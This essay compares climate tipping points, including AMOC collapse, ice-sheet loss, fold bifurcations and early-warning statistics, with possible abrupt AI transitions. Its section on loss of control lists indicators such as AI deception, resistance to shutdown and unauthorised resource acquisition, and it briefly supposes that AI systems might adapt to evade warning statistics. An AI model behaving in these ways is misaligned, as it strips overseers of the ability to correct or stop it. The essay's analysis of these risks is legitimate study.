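# Climate Tipping Points as an Analogue for Abrupt Transitions in AI Capability and Control

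## How climate tipping points work, and which AI transitions are compared with them

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system's own feedbacks carry it to a different state. Climate scientists use the term for large parts of the Earth system that may shift in this way as the planet warms. Well-known candidates include the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, the Amazon rainforest, and the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of ocean currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. A system's control parameter is the slowly changing outside condition that pushes it towards its threshold, such as warming or an inflow of meltwater.

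David Armstrong McKay, who led a 2022 reassessment of the evidence on climate tipping points, told McKenzie (2025), in *‘Metaphors can grow legs’*, that he traces the phrase "tipping point" to a 1950s paper on racial segregation. Malcolm Gladwell's book made it popular in 2000. Climate scientists began to use it informally a few years later, and a 2008 paper led by Timothy Lenton defined it formally.

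People have similar worries about artificial intelligence: that AI capabilities might jump ahead of the trend, that AI research might begin to accelerate itself, or that people might lose the ability to stop or correct the systems they have built. Climate science has a mathematical theory of sudden shifts and statistics meant to warn of them, but whether these tools work on AI is an open question. The comparison might be only a figure of speech, or its useful part might be the rules for acting when nobody knows where a threshold lies. Few published works connect the two fields directly, so the comparison has to start with the claims of climate theory.

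### The salt feedback in the Atlantic

Warm, salty surface water flows north through the Atlantic, losing heat to the air until it becomes dense enough to sink in the seas around Greenland. It then returns south at depth. Instruments at 26°N have tracked the flow since 2004. It averaged 16.9 sverdrups (Sv; 1 Sv is a million cubic metres of water per second) from 2004 to 2022, according to *Feedback Processes causing an AMOC Collapse in the Community Earth System Model* (Vanderborght, van Westen and Dijkstra, 2024).

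The circulation carries salt into the North Atlantic, where it makes the surface water heavier and helps it sink. If extra fresh water enters from rain, rivers or melting ice, the surface water becomes less salty and therefore lighter, so less of it sinks and the circulation weakens. A weaker circulation carries less salt up from the south, so the north freshens further and the circulation weakens again, even if no more fresh water arrives. Oceanographers call this loop the salt-advection feedback (advection is transport by a current). The same loop keeps a strong circulation strong, because it continues to bring salt north.

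Heat has the opposite effect, because a weaker circulation also carries less warmth north, which cools the northern water and makes it sink more readily. *Optimal Transition Paths for AMOC Collapse and Recovery* (2023) credits the oceanographer Henry Stommel with discovering in 1961 that these two loops compete. Stommel modelled the ocean as two boxes of water that exchange heat and salt, and found that with the same supply of fresh water, the boxes could settle into either of two stable patterns of flow.

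A real ocean has many feedbacks that the two-box model leaves out, and they might outweigh the salt-advection feedback. *Conservation Constraints and Distributed Advective Memory in a Reduced Model* (2026) recounts how modellers have since found the same two-state behaviour in much more complex models, up to coupled models of ocean and atmosphere. Vanderborght and colleagues measured the feedbacks during a collapse in a run of the Community Earth System Model, a complex climate model. In that run, the modellers kept greenhouse gases at pre-industrial levels and added fresh water to the Atlantic between 20°N and 50°N. They increased the flow by only 0.0003 Sv a year so that the simulated ocean stayed close to equilibrium. The circulation collapsed at about 0.53 Sv, around model year 1758. Vanderborght's team then split the change in the density difference between the North and South Atlantic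 into its causes. The salt-advection feedback contributed most. Changes in sea-ice melt and in the exchange of fresh water with the air acted in the same direction, while the ocean's horizontal gyres opposed them.

That run was meant to study the mechanism, not to make a forecast, since nobody expects fresh water to increase so evenly for seventeen centuries. It also exposed a weakness in the models. The salt feedback becomes active only when the overturning circulation brings net salt into the Atlantic at its southern edge. Measurements indicate that this happens in the present ocean, but it does not happen in many current climate models, which implies that their circulation is too stable.

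*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) gives a best estimate of 50 years for the circulation to collapse, with a range of 15 to 300. It estimates, with low confidence, that 4°C of warming would trigger the collapse, with a range of 1.4°C to 8°C. Scientists dispute how close the circulation is to its threshold, and Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* does not rule out that it has already passed one.

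### The feedbacks that make ice loss self-sustaining

Greenland's ice sheet is so thick that its surface sits high up, in cold air. As the surface melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster, a process called the melt-elevation feedback. According to *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025), once the surface falls below a critical height, the loss continues even if warming stops or reverses. The sheet holds enough water to raise sea level by about seven metres.

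Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock well below sea level. The grounding line is where the ice lifts off the bed and begins to float. In many basins the bed slopes downwards towards the interior, so a grounding line that retreats inland reaches thicker ice. More ice flows out where the ice is thicker, so the sheet thins and the line retreats further, until it reaches higher ground. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability. In 2022, Armstrong McKay and colleagues reported that the grounding line at Thwaites Glacier was about 30 kilometres from a ridge under the ice and retreating by about one kilometre a year. Modelling studies differ on whether that part of the coast has passed its tipping point.

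In another proposed mechanism, tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight once the floating shelves in front of them are gone. This mechanism has much less support, and nobody has yet observed it in Antarctica.

The Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets both have a best-estimate threshold near 1.5°C of warming, far below the AMOC's, but they would take far longer to collapse. The 2022 reassessment estimates that Greenland's ice would take about 10,000 years to disappear (range 1,000 to 15,000) and West Antarctica's about 2,000 years (range 500 to 13,000). Warming further past the threshold shortens these times, down to the lower ends of the ranges.

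Scientists disagree about whether a process that takes ten thousand years should count as "tipping". Some reserve the term for changes faster than their cause. Armstrong McKay and colleagues require only that the change sustain itself past a threshold and proceed at a pace that the system determines. Under their definition, people could cross a tipping point within a decade, and the resulting change could take centuries. An AI transition could in principle also be self-sustaining, hard to undo, and slow enough that no single month looks dramatic.

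The requirement of self-sustaining change also excludes most amplifying feedbacks in the climate. Arctic summer sea ice has such a feedback, since dark open water absorbs more sunlight than white ice and melts more of it. Yet the ice has shrunk roughly in line with cumulative emissions, other processes shed the extra heat, and models show no point past which the loss would continue on its own. Whether change sustains itself depends on the strength of the feedback. If each unit of change produces half a unit more on its next pass, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to 2, so the feedback doubles the original change and then stops. At nine tenths, it multiplies the original change by ten. The change runs away only when each pass adds at least as much as the one before, and it then continues until something else weakens the feedback.

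### The fold: a threshold in one equation

The simplest mathematical tipping point has the equation

dx/dt = μ − x²

Here x is the state of the system, such as the strength of a current, and μ is the control parameter. The left side is the rate at which x changes. The system rests where the right side equals zero, at x = √μ and x = −√μ. The state at √μ is stable because the right side is negative just above it, so x falls back, and positive just below it, so x rises back. The state at −√μ is unstable. A system that starts just above it rises to √μ, and one that starts just below it falls without limit, so −√μ is the edge of the safe region.

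As μ falls, the two states move towards each other until they meet at μ = 0, in what mathematicians call a fold bifurcation. When μ is below zero, neither state exists, so x falls from any starting point.

Stommel's ocean model contains this same equation. As an illustration, we can hold the temperature difference between his two boxes fixed and choose units in which the flow would be 1 without added fresh water. If s is the fraction of the temperature-driven flow that the salt difference cancels, the flow is 1 − s. Added fresh water, F, raises s, and the flow mixes the salt difference away, so ds/dt = F − (1 − s)s. Substituting x = ½ − s and μ = ¼ − F gives dx/dt = μ − x². The strong circulation vanishes when F reaches ¼, when the flow is still half of what it was without added fresh water. Someone who measured only the current's strength would see that it had weakened, but no obvious sign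 that the strong circulation was about to disappear.

Early-warning methods therefore look at how the system recovers from disturbances. Push x slightly away from its stable state, to √μ + ε. The equation for the displacement is

dε/dt = −2√μ ε − ε²

When ε is small, the last term is negligible and the displacement shrinks exponentially at the rate 2√μ. As μ approaches zero, so does this recovery rate. This decline is called critical slowing down. Global Tipping Points (2023), an international assessment, compares it to a ball in a well whose sides grow shallower, so the ball takes longer to roll back after the same knock.

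Because researchers can't experimentally disturb the Atlantic, they infer how quickly it recovers from its response to weather, which disturbs it constantly. Random disturbances increase the variance of x, and recovery reduces it. If the disturbances have constant strength σ and the recovery rate is k, the variance settles at σ²/(2k). Slower recovery also makes each measurement more like the previous one. The correlation between consecutive measurements, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is e^(−kΔ), where Δ is the time between them. Both statistics rise as k falls, and a rise in either is the usual early-warning signal.

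The following numbers illustrate the equation in arbitrary units and describe no real system. The noise stays constant and the sampling interval is 0.5.

| Control parameter μ | Stable state √μ | Recovery rate 2√μ | Variance, relative to the start | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.90 |

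As the control parameter falls from 1 to 0.01, the recovery rate falls from 2 to 0.2, the variance rises tenfold and the autocorrelation climbs from 0.37 to 0.90. By the second row, the control parameter has covered three quarters of the distance to the threshold, but the variance has only doubled. The variance grows from two to ten times its starting value in the final quarter, so a forecaster who waits for an unmistakable signal will get it only when the system is already close to the threshold.

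The statistics also depend on conditions that a user has to check. Stronger noise raises the variance even if stability hasn't changed. Autocorrelation avoids that problem, but its value depends on the sampling interval, so only a trend measured at a fixed interval is meaningful. The control parameter also has to drift much more slowly than the system recovers. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, point out that there is no reason to assume in advance that a given system meets this condition. An ice sheet that needs thousands of years to adjust will not stay near equilibrium while the climate warms within a century or two.

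### Why the way back is longer

By itself, the fold equation has no second stable state for the system to settle into after it tips. Real systems usually have one, and this creates hysteresis, which means that to undo the shift, the control parameter must be moved back further than the change that caused it.

A diagram of the simplified Stommel ocean shows fresh water F along the bottom and the strength of the flow up the side. The line for the strong circulation starts at the upper left, with a flow of 1 at F = 0, and slopes down to the right until it ends at F = ¼ with a flow of ½. A second line, for a weak circulation running backwards, lies just below zero and stretches across the whole width of the diagram. Between F = 0 and F = ¼, the flow can settle on either line, depending on its history. At F = 0.1, for example, it can settle at 0.89 or −0.09. A third, unstable line runs between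 the two. A flow that starts above it moves up to the strong circulation, and one that starts below it moves down to the weak one.

As F rises from zero, the system follows the upper line of the diagram to its end, then drops from ½ to about −0.2 on the lower line. Reducing F to just under ¼ does not restore the strong circulation, because the system now follows the lower line until F reaches zero. The two paths form a loop, and the width of the hysteresis is the difference between the forcing at collapse and the forcing at recovery, here ¼.

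The 2022 reassessment puts the threshold for losing the Greenland ice sheet at roughly 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, but evidence from past climates and models indicates that ice spreads over the whole island only below about 0.3 to 0.5°C. So at 1°C the present sheet can survive, although a new one could not grow to full size. In their 2025 assessment, Armstrong McKay and colleagues report a modelling study of ice loss in southern Greenland. Once the loss had raised sea level by more than 0.4 metres, reversing it fully took tens of thousands of years and required greenhouse gas levels below pre-industrial ones. Carbon Brief reports that a growing number of scientists think a weakened AMOC might not recover for centuries even if warming were reversed.

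Hysteresis is common in tipping systems but is not part of the definition. Some thresholds can be crossed in both directions at nearly the same point, and Armstrong McKay and colleagues count these as a special case so long as the change sustains itself. *Physics of an AMOC Overshoot in a Box Model* (2025) notes that the circulation need not collapse if the forcing passes its threshold and then comes back down. This is possible because a system just past its threshold collapses slowly. In the fold equation, with μ at −0.01, a system takes about 31 units of time to fall through the region where the stable state used to be, against about 3 units with μ at −1. The system can recover if the control parameter does so within that time, but afterwards the hysteresis loop applies.

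### Tipping by bifurcation, by noise and by rate

In the tipping described so far, the control parameter drifts slowly until a stable state vanishes. Ashwin and colleagues showed that a system can also tip in other ways, and distinguished three mechanisms that people had often confused.

In bifurcation-induced tipping, the slow drift of the control parameter destroys the stable state, as in the fold.

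Noise-induced tipping happens when a chance disturbance knocks a system out of a state that is still stable. In the fold equation, the disturbance has to carry x from √μ past the edge at −√μ, a distance of 2√μ. With noise of strength 0.1, for example, the typical fluctuation at μ = 1 is 0.05 and the edge is 40 times as far away, so escape is practically impossible. At μ = 0.01 the typical fluctuation is about 0.16 and the edge is only 0.2 away, so the system will almost certainly leave before μ reaches zero. The small-displacement formula behind these fluctuation sizes is only rough by then, but escape clearly becomes more likely as μ falls. Noise can also cause tipping when μ does not drift at all. One early study, which Ashwin and colleagues discuss, used a simple model of the Earth's heat balance and found random passages between a warm and a cold climate about once in 100,000 years.

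Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change too fast for the system to follow, even if no fixed threshold is crossed. Suppose μ stays at 1, so the fold comes no nearer, but the stable state moves upward at a steady speed r. At r = 0.5, the system settles into a constant lag behind the stable state. If r exceeds μ, the system can't keep pace at any lag, so it falls further behind and tips. A stable state exists at every moment, and a system placed on it would stay there if conditions stopped changing.

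Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, reproduce an example in the same heat-balance model that produced the random passages between a warm and a cold climate. They move two of its parameters between fixed starting and final values and vary only the speed of the change. The simulated temperature follows its moving equilibrium at a rate setting of 0.16 but departs from it at 0.18, and the critical value is about 0.175. Both runs have the same starting and final parameter values, so those values alone could not predict which run would depart from equilibrium.

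Only bifurcation-induced tipping is reliably preceded by critical slowing down. The derivation above assumes small displacements around a resting state that gradually loses stability. A large random shock can tip the system while recovery is still fast, so the earlier record may show no change. In rate-induced tipping, the system has moved away from its resting state, so the approximation no longer applies. Recovery around the lagging position does slow down if the speed r in the moving example rises gradually towards its critical value, because the problem becomes a fold again when x is measured from the moving target. If r jumps past the critical value, tipping occurs without this warning. Fang and colleagues list other signs that might help, including flickering, in which a noisy system visits the alternative state and returns before settling there.

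The mechanisms can also act together. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) examines models that combine a dangerous bifurcation with a fast-changing parameter. It finds several critical rates for one system, as well as points of no return that could not be predicted from either mechanism alone. Early-warning statistics that show no warning signs are therefore, at best, evidence against one route to a sudden shift, and only if the parameter is drifting slowly and the measurements are good enough.

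### Three AI transitions under comparison

Applying any of this to AI requires defining x and μ. People who write about "the AI tipping point" usually don't define them, and they use the term for at least three different transitions.

A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is much larger than the earlier trend would predict. The natural state variable is measured performance, such as the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system completes. The natural control parameter is the scale of training, meaning computing power, data and model size. The AMOC diagram follows a single ocean as more fresh water enters it, whereas a chart of AI performance against scale usually joins up separately trained models. Hysteresis therefore has no obvious meaning on such a chart. A steep step on it would be a capability jump but might not be a tipping point as climate scientists use the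 term.

Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up through its own feedback, without faster growth in human effort or other outside inputs. The state variable is the pace of progress. The candidate control parameter is the feedback gain, which is how much further progress one unit of AI progress causes in the next round of research. The gain might rise as AI systems take over more of the work of designing and testing their successors. Of the three transitions, this is the closest to the runaway condition in the climate definition, and a gain of one is the obvious candidate for a threshold. However, the control parameter and the state would not be cleanly separate, because the gain would itself change as AI improved, whereas the warming that affects an ice sheet comes largely from outside it.

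Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what AI systems do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it similarly but adds the condition that a system has diverged from its authorised limits. Without that condition, the definition also covers a society so dependent on AI systems that it can no longer switch them off, even though every system does what its owner asked. The state variable would have to measure people's remaining ability to intervene, perhaps as the share of unwanted actions they can catch and undo in time. The control parameter could be the autonomy and access that AI systems have, relative to the capacity of the people who oversee them.

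No standard instrument measures either quantity. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, instead adapts the warning methods of intelligence agencies. It grades the evidence for seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 1, the behaviour appears only in research settings. At Level 3, incidents recur in real use with a consistent pattern, and at Level 5, the mechanisms of control have failed and corrective measures no longer work. These levels count and classify incidents, but they do not measure how quickly a system returns to normal after a disturbance, which is the quantity that critical slowing down concerns. The institute also expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases, which would be equally consistent with a slow but self-sustaining shift and a decline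 with no threshold.

The table compares the candidate AI transitions with the two physical cases. The AI entries are proposals for comparison, and whether any of these transitions has a threshold is an empirical question.

| Transition | State variable | Control parameter | Feedback that could sustain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMOC collapse | Strength of the overturning | Fresh water entering the North Atlantic | Weaker flow brings less salt |
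| Greenland ice loss | Volume or height of the ice | Warming | Lower ice meets warmer air |
| Capability jump | Performance on fixed tasks | Scale of training | None evident between separately trained models |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Pace of AI progress | Feedback gain | Better AI speeds up AI research |
| Loss of control | People's ability to stop or undo what AI systems do | AI autonomy and access relative to oversight | Reliance on AI erodes the means to oversee it |

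Loss of control could also involve different types of tipping. It might follow a slow handover of decisions, which would resemble the drift towards a fold. It might instead follow one severe incident in a system that had looked well supervised, which would correspond to tipping by noise, or a period in which AI spread faster than institutions could adjust, which would correspond to tipping by rate. The usual early-warning statistics could miss tipping by noise or by rate.

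The three transitions are separate hypotheses. Performance could jump on some task while the pace of research stayed the same. Research could accelerate smoothly, with no surprise on any single test. People could gradually give up control to systems that were hardly improving. One transition might make another more likely, as the loss of an ice sheet can affect an ocean current, but that link would need its own evidence.

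## The case that tipping-point methods carry over to AI

People who expect tipping-point methods to work on AI start from the fact that the fold equation is not specific to oceans or ice. They argue that if an AI transition has a threshold of this kind, the system should recover more slowly from disturbances before it reaches the threshold, whatever the system is made of, and that people could watch for this slowing without first understanding how the system works. That would be a large advantage, because nobody has a model of AI capability, use and oversight good enough to locate a threshold.

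### Why a warning might not need a model

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 review in *Nature* by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, sets out this argument. It covers lakes, fisheries, deserts, asthma attacks, epileptic seizures, financial markets and the climate. Models of such systems are usually too inaccurate to show where a threshold lies, but near a critical point the systems share certain properties regardless of their details.

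In any system that changes according to a smooth rule, the recovery rate must fall to zero as the stable and unstable states approach each other and merge. On a plot of the system's rate of change against its state, the curve crosses zero downwards at the stable state and upwards at the unstable one. Its steepness at the stable state is the recovery rate. When the two states merge, the curve only touches zero, so its slope there is zero.

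Scheffer and colleagues work through the example dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b), with a stable state at a and the edge at b. The recovery rate is c(b − a), so it is proportional to the distance between the stable state and the edge. In more realistic models the relation is often still nearly linear. Measuring how fast a system recovers from small knocks therefore also gives some indication of how large a knock it could survive.

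A system with many variables slows down in the same way, but only along the direction in which it is about to lose stability. An observer can't identify that direction from the argument alone, and so still has to choose the right thing to measure.

Controlled experiments with lasers and nerve cells have confirmed that recovery from disturbances slows near a tipping point. Recordings of brain activity sometimes show rising variance minutes before an epileptic seizure. Scheffer's team stresses such successes because the mechanisms behind them are poorly understood, as they are in AI. The evidence is weaker for financial markets, their other example of a poorly understood system. Volatility rises before some crashes, but other crashes follow a period of calm. Traders who discover a pattern that predicts the market also profit from it until it disappears. A warning statistic for AI could fail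 in the same way if developers, or the AI systems themselves, adjusted to it.

Slowing down occurs before a fold, but it does not prove that one is approaching, since it can also appear before a steep change that is easy to reverse. For this reason, and because sudden shocks and changing noise can make the statistics misleading, Scheffer and colleagues claim only that the signals may help people judge whether a transition they already have reason to suspect is becoming more likely, though its date remains hard to predict.

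*Early warning signals for critical transitions* (2011), a later paper with almost the same title, warns that without a model of the system, the usual statistics can also require prohibitive amounts of data. It proposes using whatever partial knowledge of the system is available to reduce the amount needed. Records for AI are short, so the methods may require some of the understanding that was unnecessary according to the generality argument.

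### Signals in the market for electric cars

Researchers have looked for these signals inside individual AI systems, in experiments on drones and language models. An AI transition would also involve firms, governments and the public, so it matters whether the signals appear in human societies too. Global Tipping Points lists attempts to find them before disease outbreaks, economic shocks and shifts in online discussion. The economic attempts had varying success.

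Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, studied how electric cars are displacing petrol and diesel ones in Britain's second-hand market. They call the signals "opportunity" signals because they would welcome the shift. Here a tipping point is a critical mass of adopters, beyond which each new adopter makes the next more likely until most people have switched. This can happen because larger production makes batteries cheaper and better, more electric cars bring more chargers, and buyers influence each other. Norway's car market had already gone through such a change.

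Auto Trader, Britain's largest car-selling website, supplied daily counts of advert views from the start of 2018 to July 2023. The share of views going to electric cars jumped and then fell back five times. Two of the jumps followed government announcements in 2020 about a ban on new petrol cars, one came with a fuel shortage in 2021, and two came with rises in fuel prices in 2022. These events disturbed the market in a way that oceanographers cannot disturb the Atlantic. Boulton's team counted the days until the share had fallen three quarters of the way back to its earlier level. This recovery took more than six times as long in June 2022 as in November 2020.

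The team then removed the long-term trend and calculated autocorrelation and variance in a two-year window that they slid through the record. They summarised the trend in each with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a series that always rises and −1 for one that always falls. τ was 0.758 for autocorrelation and 0.885 for variance. When they shuffled the data 10,000 times, only 1.6 per cent of the shuffled series showed as strong a rise in autocorrelation.

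These results all agree with the theory, but each has another possible explanation. Interest in electric cars was growing throughout, so a return to the old level would tend to take longer even in a market that had lost no stability. The disturbances also differed in kind. An announcement is over in a day, whereas a high fuel price can push people towards electric cars for weeks, and the fuel events all came later. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring the relative change after each event controls for such differences, but this corrects for the size of a disturbance and not for how long it lasts.

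The significance test has a weakness too. Lennart Baumgärtner, who refereed the paper, pointed out that a single spike affects every two-year window containing it, and that shuffling removes the correlation between neighbouring days. The authors replied that they shuffled the data to destroy its memory and see which trends chance could produce. A harder and fairer comparison would have been a market with strong but constant memory, because its estimates would also drift, probably more than those from shuffled data.

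When the team divided the adverts by price, views of cars between £10,000 and £20,000 seemed to shift abruptly from December 2022, after a rise in both statistics, but most of the trends in individual price bands were not statistically significant. A second referee, Gianluca Grimalda, wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to infer a coming switch from so few episodes. Boulton and colleagues agreed that a tipping point was not yet firmly established and softened their wording. Sales have since grown, and *Turning short term demand into a sustainable used market*, from the BVRLA, the British trade body for vehicle rental and leasing, reports record growth in used electric-car sales. This growth is equally consistent with a market that has tipped and with steady adoption as prices fall.

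The study shows that researchers can apply the whole procedure to a social and technical change if they have a long daily record and some identifiable shocks. The method also requires the pressure for change to build slowly. Boulton and colleagues warn that a sudden worldwide ban on petrol cars could tip the market with no earlier signal. The release of a much more capable AI model might be equally abrupt.

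### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

These methods can warn of an AI catastrophe only if something weakens gradually beforehand. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an existential catastrophe of this form, which could be human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions could build up and weaken society's resilience until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but together may change the climate irreversibly. Most writers on the subject instead imagine a decisive event, in which a superintelligent system pursues some goal and overwhelms all resistance.

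*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites Kasirzadeh's hypothesis alongside a related idea from 2002, Nick Bostrom's slow existential "whimper", in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or its core values. Kasirzadeh adds a mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another.

In her account, AI systems first cause local disturbances in the economy, politics or the military. These disturbances spread from one subsystem to another and then amplify each other. For example, a government that expands AI surveillance may provoke resistance and respond with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time. As such effects build up, society becomes less able to correct itself, and each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability. Finally, the system reaches a critical threshold, where a small disturbance can transform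 it. For this last step, she cites the 2009 review by Scheffer's team and Lenton's 2008 paper.

Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Fabricated media have polluted public debate, hackers use household devices as weapons, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response. Riots follow and regional conflicts grow into wars, although a healthier society might have survived the same attack.

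In terms of the fold, the edge of the safe region moves closer for years, and then a shock carries the system over it. Early-warning methods suit this combination fairly well, because the loss of stability before the cyberattack might be measurable even though nobody could predict the attack itself. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the process shows partial recoveries between disruptions, and critical slowing down means that such recoveries take longer as the system nears the edge. Researchers could, for example, record how long markets take to settle after a crash caused by trading algorithms, or how long utilities take to restore service after a cyberattack. Slower recovery each year from shocks of similar size and duration would support her hypothesis, and faster recovery would count against it.

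*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the 2010 "flash crash", a small example of a cascade past a threshold. Trading algorithms reacted to one another in a spiral that wiped about a trillion dollars off the market within minutes. People then intervened and restored stability, so the crash illustrates the suddenness of a tipping point but not its irreversibility.

A newer model, from *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), gives part of the idea an explicit threshold. It assumes that AI assistance can replace the exploration that builds adaptive capacity, which is roughly the ability to cope when conditions change. Below a critical intensity of AI use, the model has two stable states, one with high capacity and one with none, separated by an unstable threshold. If capacity falls below this threshold, it declines towards zero even though the high-capacity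 state still exists. Current performance is a poor guide to capacity, because AI help can keep results good while the ability to work without it declines. The model has the structure that early-warning methods require, but it is a theoretical result about one kind of capacity and does not show that a civilisation would collapse.

Kasirzadeh leaves the question of warning indicators open. She says the values of the critical thresholds are outside her paper's scope, and suggests that setting them would take risk assessment, historical precedent, expert judgement and continual monitoring. She thinks catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that includes the fold, fits her subject well, but she doesn't apply it in detail because it is too technical. Another problem she lists as unsolved is how to recognise when a system is nearing the point where its stabilising feedbacks can no longer contain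 an escalating process. Researchers would first need to model those feedbacks, and could check the models against history and controlled experiments.

She considers the objection that so many interacting harms may be impossible to track. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it leads people to build monitoring aimed at thresholds, compounding effects and early signals. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. This is a good reason to want such monitoring, but it doesn't answer the objection that it might not be feasible.

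Accumulation doesn't guarantee a threshold either, as Arctic summer sea ice shows. The feedbacks in Kasirzadeh's account would have to be strong enough to sustain themselves, but she doesn't estimate their strength. The final step, from severe disruption to permanent collapse, is also uncertain. She argues that the modern world is far more interconnected than the civilisations that collapsed in the past, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread disruption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that failures can spread through connected systems, but argues that this doesn't establish that they could end in extinction or irreversible loss. An argument for that would also have to address what might stop the escalation and the conditions under which people could rebuild.

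### Perrier's link between thresholds and extreme losses

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025), a short paper released while under peer review, is the most direct attempt to describe AI risk using the mathematics of the fold. It concerns the tail of the loss distribution, which gives the probabilities of the most extreme losses.

The model has a state x, such as an AI system's degree of misalignment, and a control parameter α, which might be computing power, autonomy or the intensity of attacks on the system's safeguards. The value of α is random. Below a threshold α_c, the system rests in a safe state near zero and the loss Y is zero. Above it, the system jumps to a distant state, and the loss grows with the size of x there. Perrier's central claim is that for very large losses y,

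Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

where η(y) is an offset that shrinks to zero as y grows. The chance of an extreme loss would then be practically the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. A safety team could estimate it by monitoring α, without ever having seen a catastrophe.

The worked example does not fit this description. Perrier uses the potential V = x³ − αx. A potential is a landscape in which the system rolls downhill, so the equation of motion is

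dx/dt = −dV/dx = α − 3x²

Apart from the factor of 3, this is the fold equation. It has resting states at x = ±√(α/3) only when α is above zero, and the positive one is stable. But Perrier's safe state is supposed to do the reverse, existing below the threshold and vanishing above it.

Changing the sign of α fixes this, but the equation still lacks the dangerous state that the system is supposed to jump to. Perrier describes that state as growing with the square root of α − α_c. In the equation as written, the state that grows this way is the only stable one, and it rises smoothly from zero at the threshold.

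The proof of the central claim makes a different assumption, that the new state becomes infinitely large as α approaches the threshold α_c from above. The largest losses then come from values of α just past α_c. A loss exceeds y only if α falls in the narrow window between α_c and α_c + η(y), so the tail probability is the probability that α falls in that window. Perrier's formula instead gives the probability that α lies above it.

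A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose α is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.8, and the loss above it is 1/(α − 0.8). The chance of crossing the threshold is then 20 per cent.

| Loss exceeded | Values of α that cause it | Actual probability | Probability from Perrier's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.8 to 0.81 | 1% | 19% |
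| 1,000 | 0.8 to 0.801 | 0.1% | 19.9% |

The formula makes a loss above 1,000 more likely than a loss above 100. That is impossible, because every loss above 1,000 is also above 100.

Perrier also allows the state x beyond the threshold to grow as (α − α_c)^m, with a loss of |x|^p. Extreme losses then come from large values of α, but the offset α − α_c grows with the loss y, in proportion to y^(1/(mp)), whereas the central claim requires it to shrink. The loss has a heavy tail here only if α does. This version also applies a formula derived near the threshold to values of α far from it.

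Part of the argument survives. Since no loss occurs below the threshold, the probability of crossing is an upper limit on the probability of any loss, and keeping α below α_c does reduce the risk. The diverging version also yields a real result once the window replaces the exceedance. If the state grows as (α − α_c)^(−m) near the threshold, and the probability density of α there is f, then for large y

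Pr(Y > y) ≈ K f y^(−1/(mp))

where K is a constant. This is a power-law tail. In the example above mp equals 1, so a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely.

The assumptions behind it are strong. Losses must grow without limit, following a power law, as α approaches the threshold, and α must have a real chance of landing just beyond it. These assumptions imply that a system barely past the threshold does more harm than one far past it. In the example, the loss is 100 at α = 0.81 and only 5 at α = 1. It is hard to think of an AI risk that would behave like this, especially if α stands for computing power or autonomy.

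The model also does not include time. It draws a value of α and assigns a loss, so there is no recovery whose slowing could be detected. Using the model would require knowing α_c in advance, whereas Scheffer's argument was attractive because a warning might be possible without that knowledge.

Perrier calls the meaning of α open to debate and gives no way to measure x. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts AI with climate science, where researchers have defined quantities, such as temperature and sea level, and known physical or ecological models that predict most of them. Even the simplest model of AI losses requires someone to specify how large the losses would be if an adverse event occurred. Perrier acknowledges that data on AI risk are scarce and leaves matching the equations to the behaviour of real AI systems for future work.

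## The case that the comparison is only a metaphor

Borrowing the mathematics of tipping points for AI assumes that it works well in its original field. Some climate scientists doubt that the term "tipping point" is useful even in their own field. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that climate researchers adopted it to convey urgency and then applied it to so many different things that it now obscures them.

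### A term from the study of segregated neighbourhoods

Morton Grodzins did the 1950s work on racial segregation, and Thomas Schelling later turned the idea into a model. They described American neighbourhoods that "tipped" from overwhelmingly white to overwhelmingly Black once the non-white share of residents passed a threshold. Kopp and colleagues note that later evidence has put even this original case in dispute.

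James Hansen was one of the first climate scientists to use the phrase "tipping point", in a 2005 lecture. He later told a state regulator that the emissions of a single coal plant in Iowa could push ice sheets past a tipping point, and that blocking the plant might itself be a social tipping point towards better policy. Lenton's 2008 paper acknowledged that few tipping points had been convincingly established, but justified its survey by the political demand for temperature targets.

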